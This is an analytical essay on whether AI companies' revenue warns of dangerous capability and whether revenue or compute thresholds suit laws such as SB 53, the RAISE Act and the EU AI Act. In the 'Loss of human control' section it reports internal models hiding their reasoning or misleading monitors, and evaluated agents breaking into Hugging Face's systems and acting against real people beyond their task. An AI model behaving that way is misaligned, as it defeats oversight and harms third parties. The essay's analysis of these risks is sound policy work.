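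Forecasts over a shorter period have also been more accurate than Todd's results might suggest. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median predictions were mostly close. Forecasters expected a FrontierMath score of 40%, for example, and the result was 40.7%, but they underestimated progress on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, by 20 percentage points. Todd adds that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment or total economic output by now.

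### What moves one without the other

Revenue can change a great deal while the models stay the same:

- Developers change their prices. Anthropic estimates that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, and with the same usage, its revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%. Customers probably used more because it was cheaper, so the true effect is smaller.
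- Customers switch suppliers. Anthropic's five largest customers bring in about a quarter of its revenue, so a decision by one of them could noticeably change its growth. Adding the two companies together removes switches between them, but not those to Google or to cheaper Chinese models.
- Computing power runs short. Anthropic spent $5 billion in the third quarter on expensive short-term capacity, according to Sacra. A developer that could not get or afford such capacity would have to limit how much its customers used.
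- Free users start to bring in money. OpenAI's advertising run rate has risen from $2 billion to $3 billion, about 6% of its total, according to Huxiu. Much of that comes from people who previously paid nothing.
- A developer enforces its rules. Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its terms supplied 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $2 billion. It could lose that income by banning them.

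Capability can also rise with little effect on revenue, as it has in mathematics. Google can earn money from a better model by using it to improve search, but that income appears as search advertising, and Epoch AI excludes it from its estimates of AI revenue.

A more capable model may be unpleasant to use. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on November 17, 2026, and several early testers publicly complained about it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model very smart but acknowledged that the company had a lot of work to do to make its models easier to use. Huxiu reports that GPT-6.2 accounted for 5.9% of spending by developers who pay for direct access to models, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same stage.

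Press reports partly blame GPT-6.2 for OpenAI's two months of flat revenue, but the model was on sale for only the last two weeks, so it can't explain most of that period. Forlini also mentions strong competition from Anthropic and Google, which could have held back sales throughout.

Finally, a developer can keep its strongest model for its own use, and then it brings in no customer revenue.

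## Does revenue warn of dangerous capability?

Customers pay for some of the abilities that make AI dangerous, above all coding, so revenue can give some warning of danger. But an attacker can use an AI that is far too unreliable for most businesses, and some dangerous abilities are never sold. When a developer does sell a dangerous model, the revenue arrives months after the model has the ability.

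### One success can be enough

Some misuse requires only one success in many attempts. If an AI has a 5% chance of succeeding at a task and its attempts are independent, it will succeed at least once in 100 attempts 99.4% of the time (1 − 0.95^100). A firm that needs all 100 attempts to succeed, with the same confidence, needs an AI that succeeds 99.994% of the time on each attempt. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is called pass@k, and the chance that all k succeed is called pass^k.

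Tests have found success rates that would be more useful to an attacker than to a business. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models on "cyber ranges", which are simulated company networks. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed one range in six of ten attempts and another in three of ten. Few firms would rely on unchecked work that fails seven times in ten, but an attacker making five independent attempts at that rate would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Both networks were small and undefended, so real ones should be harder to attack.

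Some lawful work also needs only one success. Musheno's explainer for CSIS describes researchers who used AI to design viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 designs, and 16 worked, or about 5%. That was a good result because laboratory tests showed which designs to keep.

### When more attempts don't help

The 99.4% figure holds only if the attempts are independent. Suppose the AI always succeeds against five targets in every hundred and never against the other 95. Its average success rate is still 5%, but a hundred attempts on one randomly chosen target have only a 5% chance of producing any success, because every attempt on the same target has the same result. An attacker who will accept any of the hundred targets can try each one and still succeed. Correlated failures therefore protect a particular organisation much better than they protect the public.

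Results on the Institute's hardest range, Zero Energy, look correlated in this way. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. Extra attempts apparently wouldn't have helped someone using GPT-5.6 Sol. None of the three models had the low but useful success rate at which repeated attempts help. Twelve successes don't prove near-perfect reliability, though, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed 12 times in a row about one time in twenty.

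The cost of each attempt also matters. At a 5% success rate, an attacker needs 20 attempts on average to succeed once. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy was $168, so 20 attempts at that price would cost $3,360. If each attempt instead took a month of laboratory work and $20,000 of materials, one success would take 20 months and cost $400,000 on average.

An attacker may also get caught. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure has a chance d of ending the campaign, the chance of succeeding before discovery is

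p / [p + (1 − p)d]

With p at 5% and d at 10%, this is about 34%, far below 99.4%. For a 90% chance, the attacker would need an AI that succeeds on 47% of attempts. Good detection therefore narrows the gap between the success rate an attacker needs and the one a business needs.

Defenders and attackers can both learn from failures. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, suggests that early cases of AI-assisted fraud might lead banks to invest more in detecting it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that a patient attacker can recover from failed attempts and learn from them, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed.

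### An attacker doesn't pay for the damage

In the break-even formula, a firm pays L for every error it misses. If a failed attack destroys a hospital's records, the hospital pays and the attacker doesn't. An attacker who ignores that harm breaks even when

p = cost of an attempt / gain from a success

If an attempt costs $200 and a success brings in $100,000, the attacker breaks even at a reliability of 0.2%, whereas the firm that used AI for tax filings needed 96%.

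The risk of punishment raises the success rate an attacker needs. Suppose each failure carries a 1% chance of arrest, and the attacker would pay $500,000 to avoid arrest. Each failure then costs the attacker another $5,000 on average, and the required success rate rises to about 5%. That is still much lower than most firms would accept, and an attacker beyond the reach of the police can ignore the risk of arrest.

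### Abilities that developers don't sell

No company can legally sell help with biological weapons, so a model could become much better at giving it without increasing its developer's revenue.

Developers also withhold models that would sell. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, largely because of the model's cybersecurity skills (*System Card*, 2026). It instead gave selected organisations access for defensive work. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic funded $100 million of their use through credits, so some of that use brought in no money.

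OpenAI soon sold a model with similar cyber ability. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives average success rates on the Institute's expert-level tasks of 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview, a difference within the margin of error. Willison (2026) pointed out on April 30 that GPT-5.5 was already on general sale. The Decoder also reports that critics thought Mythos had not improved enough on earlier models to justify Anthropic's restrictions. Someone who watched only Anthropic's sales would have missed this ability, and OpenAI's sales would not have revealed it either, because OpenAI doesn't publish its revenue by use.

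In June Anthropic began selling one model in two forms. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that Fable 5 is for general use and passes questions on some risky topics to a weaker model, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and is available only to a small group of approved users. The safeguards affect fewer than 5% of Fable 5's sessions on average, so Fable 5 can earn nearly as much as an unrestricted model would. Its revenue therefore reveals little about what the model could do without the safeguards. Prices don't reveal this either, because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists the same price for both versions.

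Companies keep other models internal. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They say that both companies have models far more powerful than any they have released, and that many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. The sources are anonymous, but the companies' public results in mathematics confirm that strong unreleased models exist. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

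Some people want AI companies to keep their strongest models in-house permanently and offer outsiders access only through products for particular fields. Revenue from those products would depend on what the companies chose to sell.

### How late the revenue arrives

Anthropic's staff began to use an early version of Mythos Preview widely on February 24, 2026. The company put its first model of that class on general sale 15 weeks later, on June 9. Revenue for the third quarter, the first full quarter in which customers could buy such a model, became known only in late October. A warning based on that figure would have come eight months after staff began using the early version widely.

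The revenue figures would also have been misleading. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, when Fable 5 was on sale for at most three weeks, and grew by less than 50% in the third. A regulator who took the second-quarter surge as a warning would have been right that a more dangerous model existed, but mostly by luck, because other models brought in nearly all of that money. The slower growth in the third quarter would then have given the regulator false reassurance.

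### The case for watching revenue

The argument about repeated attempts applies to whole operations, and a long operation has many steps. The range that Mythos Preview completed in six of ten attempts has 32 steps. An agent that can't recover from errors must get each step right 91% of the time to finish all 32 in one of every 20 attempts, and 99.7% of the time to finish them in nine of every ten. Serious misuse may therefore depend on the same ability to do long tasks reliably without supervision that firms pay for.

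Training for useful work can also produce dangerous skills. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic didn't train the model on security tasks, and its security skills came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. Ordinary commercial products can then spread these skills. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes hacking exercises that most novices failed in 2025, even with eight hours and the best chatbots of the time. People without cyber expertise can now solve all of them with agents that anyone can install.

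Scores for paid work and for risky skills have recently risen together. These figures come from Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*:

| Model | Freelance projects completed (Remote Labor Index) | Cybersecurity (CyScenarioBench) | Protein design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 / Mythos 5.1 | 17.9% | 61.7% | 79.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 67.6% | 82.6% |
| Fable 5.2 / Mythos 5.2 | 41.3% | 76.3% | 85.1% |

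The freelance scores are for the versions on general sale, and the other two columns are for versions with fewer safeguards or none. The three models rank in the same order in every column. Three models from one developer can't establish a rule, and freelance scores don't measure revenue. But if a model that completes more freelance projects also earns more, revenue should rise with these risky skills over time.

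Revenue also pays for the computing power that developers use to build stronger models. Mowshowitz calculates from Anthropic's share prospectus that the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, so customers' payments must have covered most of its costs so far. Its commitments to buy computing power total roughly $800 billion, about ten times its annual run rate in late October, so it will need much more revenue or much more investment. On this view, high revenue is a better indicator of how much a company can spend on its next models than of how dangerous its current ones are.

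### Comparing the hazards

How well revenue works as a warning depends on whether customers buy the skill that makes a particular harm possible.

| Hazard | Related work that customers pay for | How revenue can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Coding and computer security | It rises with the danger over years but misses sudden jumps |
| Biological weapons | Drug research and other laboratory science | It can stay low while the danger grows |
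| Automated AI research | Coding | It lags behind, and could fall as the danger rises |
| Loss of human control | Agents that work without supervision | It can overstate or understate the danger |

### Cyberattack

Cyber time horizons give the most direct comparison with revenue. The AI Security Institute estimates how long an expert would need for each of its cyber tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 the Institute estimated that horizons were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months.

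The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate study by Lyptus Research, which tested ten security professionals. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about three hours, and the length of task that models can complete at that success rate has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024.

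At these doubling times, cyber horizons were growing 4.3-fold to 5.9-fold a year. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew about 4.6-fold in 2025. The similarity supports the case for watching revenue, but any two quantities that grow quickly will look related. The same caveat applies to the link between revenue and the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Then cyber ability jumped. If Sonnet 4.5 was on the Institute's trend line, the best models should have reached an 80% horizon of about 40 minutes by April 2026. Instead, Mythos Preview completed all six of the Institute's longest tasks every time, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours. The Institute could no longer measure the horizon well because its tasks were too short. It also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, which understates the models' ability. The expert times are uncertain because the Institute measured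 them for just over a third of its tasks and estimated the rest.

An 80% horizon also suits a buyer better than an attacker who can tolerate many failures. On METR's curve, the earlier example of an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours has an 80% horizon of 1.8 hours but a 5% horizon of about 400 hours. Ord's model puts the 5% horizon at 43 hours. Neither 5% figure is reliable so far from the measured range, but both are many times longer than the horizon that testers usually publish.

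Revenue can stay flat even when a model's capability jumps. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that the Zero Energy range has stronger defences than the Institute's earlier ranges and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429 to solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, took 15.4 hours and $168. OpenAI's revenue run rate stayed flat from the end of September to the end of November. GPT-6.2 had been on sale for only two weeks by then, but revenue would have to respond that quickly to be a useful warning.

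The test doesn't show what a member of the public could do with the model. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the Institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The Institute still considers the results consistent with OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models.

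Safeguards also protect less once open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have similar abilities. The AI Security Institute found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber ability. If that gap holds, an open-weight model could match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. People who run such a model on their own computers pay its developer nothing, so this danger could spread widely without any matching revenue.

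Cybersecurity has a large legal market because defenders need many of the same skills as attackers. OpenAI's finance chief named cybersecurity as one source of the company's growth. A separate figure for security sales would be more informative than total revenue, but it would still combine growth from better models with growth from wider use of old ones.

### Biological weapons

In its September 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic gives only approved users direct access to Mythos 5.1 and sells Fable 5.1 with biological safeguards.

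Written help may not be enough for someone to complete the physical work, and it made no clear difference in the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models. Karnofsky suggested testing whether an AI can guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making such a weapon. Such a test would be slow and expensive, but it would measure the danger far more directly than sales do.

Sales to drug companies can't replace a test of whether AI helps novices do harm. Musheno compares an actor's resources to the rungs of a ladder, with AI supplying some of the missing ones. A drug company already has laboratories, materials and trained staff, so the help it buys may be of little use to a novice. Its spending on AI could rise quickly while novices remained unable to do harm. Novices could also become more capable of harm without any rise in spending, if a model solved a problem that had stopped them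 but that professionals had never found difficult, because drug companies would pay nothing extra for that ability.

Treating low revenue as reassuring is the more serious error. Developers block dangerous uses and nobody can legally buy them, so revenue from them would be close to zero whether or not the model had dangerous capabilities.

### Automated AI research

Revenue is most informative about capability in AI research, because coding is both a large part of that research and a leading source of AI sales. But even there, the developer benefits before its customers do. The AI Futures Project cites a survey in which Anthropic's staff put their coding uplift at 1.25 in September 2025, with Sonnet 4.5, which customers could buy. In a second survey about seven months later, staff put it at 4 with Mythos Preview, which was not on general sale. Employees probably overestimate these gains,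 and the two surveys used different samples and averages.

The AI Futures Project gives coding uplift more weight than revenue in its forecasts, partly because nobody knows how much revenue to expect when AI can replace a company's programmers.

Safety evaluations are a more direct test than revenue of whether AI is speeding up research. Anthropic's threshold is AI that compresses two years of progress into one. In April 2026 the company concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed it, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. METR later estimated that AI had helped roughly double the pace of Anthropic's progress, which would put the company close to its threshold, but the estimate is very uncertain.

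Anthropic's customers can't buy all the help with AI research that its own staff can use. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the models' safety documents, lists work on frontier AI models among the uses that trigger Fable 5's safeguards, alongside biology and cybersecurity. The reviewer notes that Anthropic may be protecting itself from competitors as well as guarding against danger.

Revenue could even fall as this danger grows. Suppose a developer uses 60% of its computing power to serve customers and 40% for research. If it moves half of the customers' share to research, research gets 1.75 times as much computing power, and revenue may halve. A company might choose this if it expected its AI to speed up research enough to make up for the lost sales. The possibility is worth taking seriously because Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as making self-improving AI the core of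 its business plan.

### Loss of human control

Firms want agents that can work for longer without supervision, and an agent that escapes human control could do more harm with that ability. But customers also want agents that follow instructions, so revenue may rise because developers have made their models easier to control.

Safer agents can cause more total harm. If a developer halves the rate of serious misbehaviour and customers then use its agents four times as much, the number of incidents doubles. Revenue might rise fourfold over the same period, which would overstate the increase in harm and would not show that the model had improved.

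Customers also see only part of a model's behaviour. Mills reports that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or give monitors a false account of it. A model that did this well could sell as easily as an honest one until customers discovered the deception.

Evaluations before release also have limits. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far by nearly every measure, meaning the most likely to behave as intended. Yet the company rated the risk from misaligned behaviour as higher than for earlier models, though still very low, because a more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. For the first time, the company spent 24 hours checking a model's alignment before letting its staff use it widely.

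Harm can also occur long before a developer sells anything. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were under evaluation and earning no revenue broke into Hugging Face's systems. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes agents in one of the Institute's own tests that went beyond their assigned task and took sustained action against real people. The Institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and tightened its controls on internet access.

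### False alarms

Revenue can also surge when no model has gained a new ability. If a developer persuaded another million programmers to use an existing coding agent, and each spent $856 a month on it, the developer's run rate would rise by more than $10 billion, which is more than Anthropic's total run rate at the start of 2026.

Wider use gives more people the chance to misuse a model, but a regulator would respond differently to that risk than to a new dangerous ability. More customers might call for better monitoring of accounts, while a new dangerous ability might call for a delay in release.

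Frequent false alarms would make a revenue surge weak evidence of a dangerous jump in ability. Suppose such a jump occurs in one quarter out of ten, and revenue surges in 60% of the quarters with a jump and in 30% of the others, because existing models are spreading. A surge would then raise the chance that a jump has occurred from 10% to only 18%. A regulator who acted on every surge would be wrong more than four times out of five and would still miss 40% of the jumps.

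Revenue figures for each model would prevent some of these false alarms. If most of the revenue growth came from models that evaluators had already tested, it would probably reflect wider use. If it came from a new model, evaluators would have a stronger reason to test that model again, with its safeguards switched off.

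## Should laws use a developer's revenue to decide who is regulated?

Lawmakers already use revenue to decide which AI developers must follow safety rules, although a jump in revenue is a poor warning of dangerous capability. A revenue threshold is a fairly good way to identify companies that can afford to comply, but a bad way to identify those likely to build dangerous systems, because a model can be dangerous before it earns much or without ever going on sale.

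Suppose a set of safety rules costs every developer $2 million a year. A developer with $20 million in revenue would spend 10% of it on compliance, and one with $5 billion would spend 0.04%. This is a good reason to go easier on the smaller company, but it doesn't show what the company's model can do. If the rules cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster at the smaller company by more than 0.2 percentage points, their benefit to society exceeds their cost, even if the company can't afford them. In that case, a government could pay part of the cost or simplify the rules instead of exempting the company.

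### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. It applies two tests, according to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation:

- A "frontier developer" has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning.
- A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, counting companies under common control.

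Every frontier developer has to publish basic facts about each model it releases, protect whistleblowers, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Only large frontier developers have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments for each new model, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use. They are also the only ones that can be fined, up to $1 million per violation, for breaking the publication and reporting rules.

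Officially, the revenue test is meant to identify developers with substantial resources. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page says the department must recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, how to keep the test aimed at "well-resourced" developers. The legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might also pose catastrophic risks one day, which could require another law.

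The $500 million revenue threshold came from political bargaining. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, records that legislators raised the threshold from $100 million to address opponents' concerns. They also dropped independent audits and cut the maximum fine from $10 million.

Revenue from the previous year can be badly out of date. Anthropic's revenue was $386 million in 2024. If SB 53 had applied in 2025, Anthropic would have been exempt from the law's heavier duties all year, while its annualized revenue rose from $0.9 billion to $9 billion and it released Claude Opus 4.5. The original $100 million threshold would have covered it.

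New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses the same two tests as California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

The original version of New York's RAISE Act had no revenue test. According to JD Supra, a legal news service, it defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing for such models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes how the amendment replaced that definition with California's revenue test. A startup that had spent $200 million of its investors' money on computing but sold almost nothing would have had the heavier duties under the original act, but not under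 the amended one.

A federal law could override both states' thresholds. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and California's technology department must follow any federal definition that is consistent with the state law's purposes.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has no revenue test for general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities". The act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold.

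When the European Commission decides whether to designate a general-purpose AI model as posing systemic risk, it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the EU AI Act, which include benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and the number of users. The act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. User numbers measure a model's reach better than revenue does, because they include people who pay nothing. But nobody has to register to run an open-weight model on their own computer, so a widely used open model could have few registered users.

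The Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their developers since August 2, 2026, as The Next Web reported that month.

### The investors' case for revenue

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has argued for revenue thresholds. It invests in startups, so it would benefit if they were exempt. *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (Appenzeller and Perault, 2025), written for the firm, points out that small developers have to train expensive models to compete with large developers, so a threshold based on training cost or computing covers both. Revenue comes later, once a company has customers, and can pay for lawyers and auditors.

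Appenzeller and Perault also argue that training costs are hard to assign. The Chinese company DeepSeek made one of its models by training Meta's open Llama model on examples of reasoning. They estimate that the final training run cost less than $1,000, but that the research behind the examples very likely cost millions. If a regulator counted all of both companies' research and development on the related models, the total would be close to $1 billion. A $100 million cost threshold could therefore include or exclude the same model, depending on what the regulator counted.

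This is a strong objection to training-cost thresholds, but it supports using revenue only to tell large companies from small ones, not to find dangerous models. Appenzeller and Perault write that a Texas legislator's proposed revenue threshold of $100 billion would probably still separate startups from larger companies. In autumn 2026 Anthropic's revenue run rate was about $80 billion and OpenAI's about $50 billion, so that threshold would have exempted both companies, even though OpenAI had rated its own model "Critical" for cybersecurity.

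Revenue isn't a perfect guide to what a company can afford. As Appenzeller and Perault note, a young AI company may have substantial revenue and even higher costs. Anthropic, by contrast, had only $41 million in revenue in 2023 but enough money from investors to train leading models. Lawmakers who want to spare companies without resources should consider the money a company has raised as well as its sales.

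### Profit as a definition of AGI

OpenAI and Microsoft went further and used profit to define a level of capability. In December 2024, *The Information* reported that a 2023 agreement between them treated OpenAI as having reached AGI once its systems could generate about $100 billion in profit for its early investors. The definition mattered because Microsoft's rights did not extend to technology that OpenAI built after reaching AGI.

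Profit is an attractive test in a contract about dividing money because accountants can check it. But it has the same weakness as revenue, since a company could reach the target without building AGI, or build AGI and miss the target. In October 2025 the companies announced new terms that replaced the financial test with a judgment about capability. Under these terms, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI.

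### Why training compute has become a weaker guide

Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, was once a good stand-in for capability. Epoch AI, in an article written with staff of Google DeepMind, explains that when the EU drafted its act, pre-training took 90% to 99% of the total. Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and more of it reliably produced a better model. The article gives three reasons why the link has weakened:

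- Some computing now improves a model much more than the rest. OpenAI's o1-high probably needed less than 10% more computing than GPT-4o, the model it was apparently built on. Its score on GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark, was 77%, against 48% for GPT-4o.
- Developers use computing in ways that the rules may not count. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities and needed only 3% of the computing.
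- A model's abilities also depend on its tools and scaffold. Claude Code made Claude a far better programmer without any extra training.

Distillation could let a capable model fall below California's threshold. If one company trains a model with 10^27 operations and another distils it with 3% as many, or 3 × 10^25, the second company's model is above the EU's threshold but below California's. New York's original act explicitly covered some distilled models, but the amended act doesn't.

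The models that a fixed computing threshold covers also change over time. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* notes that training efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, a developer could match today's 10^26-operation model in four years with an eighth of the computing. Meanwhile, ordinary models will pass the threshold as computing gets cheaper. Crowell & Moring's *California’s Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers* cites a forecast of about 30 models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

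Compute still has practical advantages. A developer knows before training starts roughly how much it will use, auditors can check the figure afterwards, and the most capable models will probably still be among those trained with the most compute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which an expert group wrote at the governor's request, recommends using compute only as an easy first filter, if at all.

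### Regulating companies instead of models

Some researchers would regulate the whole company rather than each model, for reasons that don't depend on revenue. A company's security, treatment of whistleblowers and use of unreleased models affect everything it builds, and it may change its models faster than a regulator can classify them. Epoch AI suggests such rules as one way to avoid disputes about which computing counts. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for this approach and suggest spending on AI research and development as a possible trigger. Unlike revenue, research spending can identify a developer before it has any customers.

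*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns against using general measures of company size, such as headcount, to decide who is regulated, because Anthropic and OpenAI may look small by them. Such measures can also cover huge firms in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. Measuring AI research spending avoids covering those firms, but it would still miss a small laboratory that built a dangerous model cheaply.

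### Three developers

Three invented developers show how the triggers differ:

- A bank with $20 billion in revenue trains a weak model to write letters to customers, using 10^23 operations.
- A laboratory with $30 million in revenue sells a model that is very good at hacking. Efficient methods kept its training to 5 × 10^25 operations.
- A startup trains a powerful model with 3 × 10^26 operations and investors' money. It sells nothing and uses the model only for its own AI research.

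A good safety rule would leave out the bank and include the laboratory and the startup.

| Trigger | Bank | Laboratory | Startup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue above $500 million | Included | Left out | Left out |
| Compute above 10^26 operations | Left out | Left out | Included |
| Compute above 10^25 operations | Left out | Included | Included |
| Capability test | Left out | Included, if somebody tests the model | Included, if somebody tests the model |
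| SB 53's heavier duties (revenue and compute) | Left out | Left out | Left out |

A revenue test alone misclassifies all three. SB 53 corrects the mistake about the bank by adding a compute test, but not the other two, because the heavier duties apply only to developers that meet both tests.

SB 53 requires only large frontier developers to report on the risks of internal use, so the startup can avoid these reports even though it uses its model only internally. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, but it wouldn't have to publish anything about the model, because that duty begins when an outsider gets access. The EU's AI Act may not cover the startup either. SpringLex's *Annex XIII* reproduces a definition that excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

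The rule on internal use applies to OpenAI and Anthropic because the models they sell bring in far more than $500 million. Both reportedly have much stronger models that they haven't released. Revenue from the models they sell would bring those unreleased models under the law, which is an argument for looking at the whole company.

Capability tests classify all three developers correctly, but only after training and only if the tests are reliable. Someone also has to run them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points to an earlier New York law that let companies decide whether it applied to them, and many concluded that it didn't. Under SB 53, each large developer also writes its own capability thresholds.

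### Combining the tests

How a law combines its tests matters as much as which tests it uses. If a developer must meet every test to be regulated, adding a test can only shorten the list of regulated companies. A capability test can bring in a small laboratory that the compute test missed, but only if meeting one test is enough. The EU's act is closer to this second design because the Commission can designate a capable model whatever its training compute, although regulators have to notice the model first.

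Laws should probably use compute to decide which models to test, add any model flagged by evaluators or in incident reports, and base the main safety duties on the test results. The startup's model would then be tested before the startup used it widely, even though the startup had no customers.

Revenue could still determine how much each company pays. Once the RAISE Act takes effect, New York will divide the cost of its new AI office among large developers. A small laboratory with a dangerous model could get public help with testing. Fines could also rise with revenue. California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which is less than seven minutes of revenue for Anthropic at its autumn run rate. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $80 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $2.4 billion.
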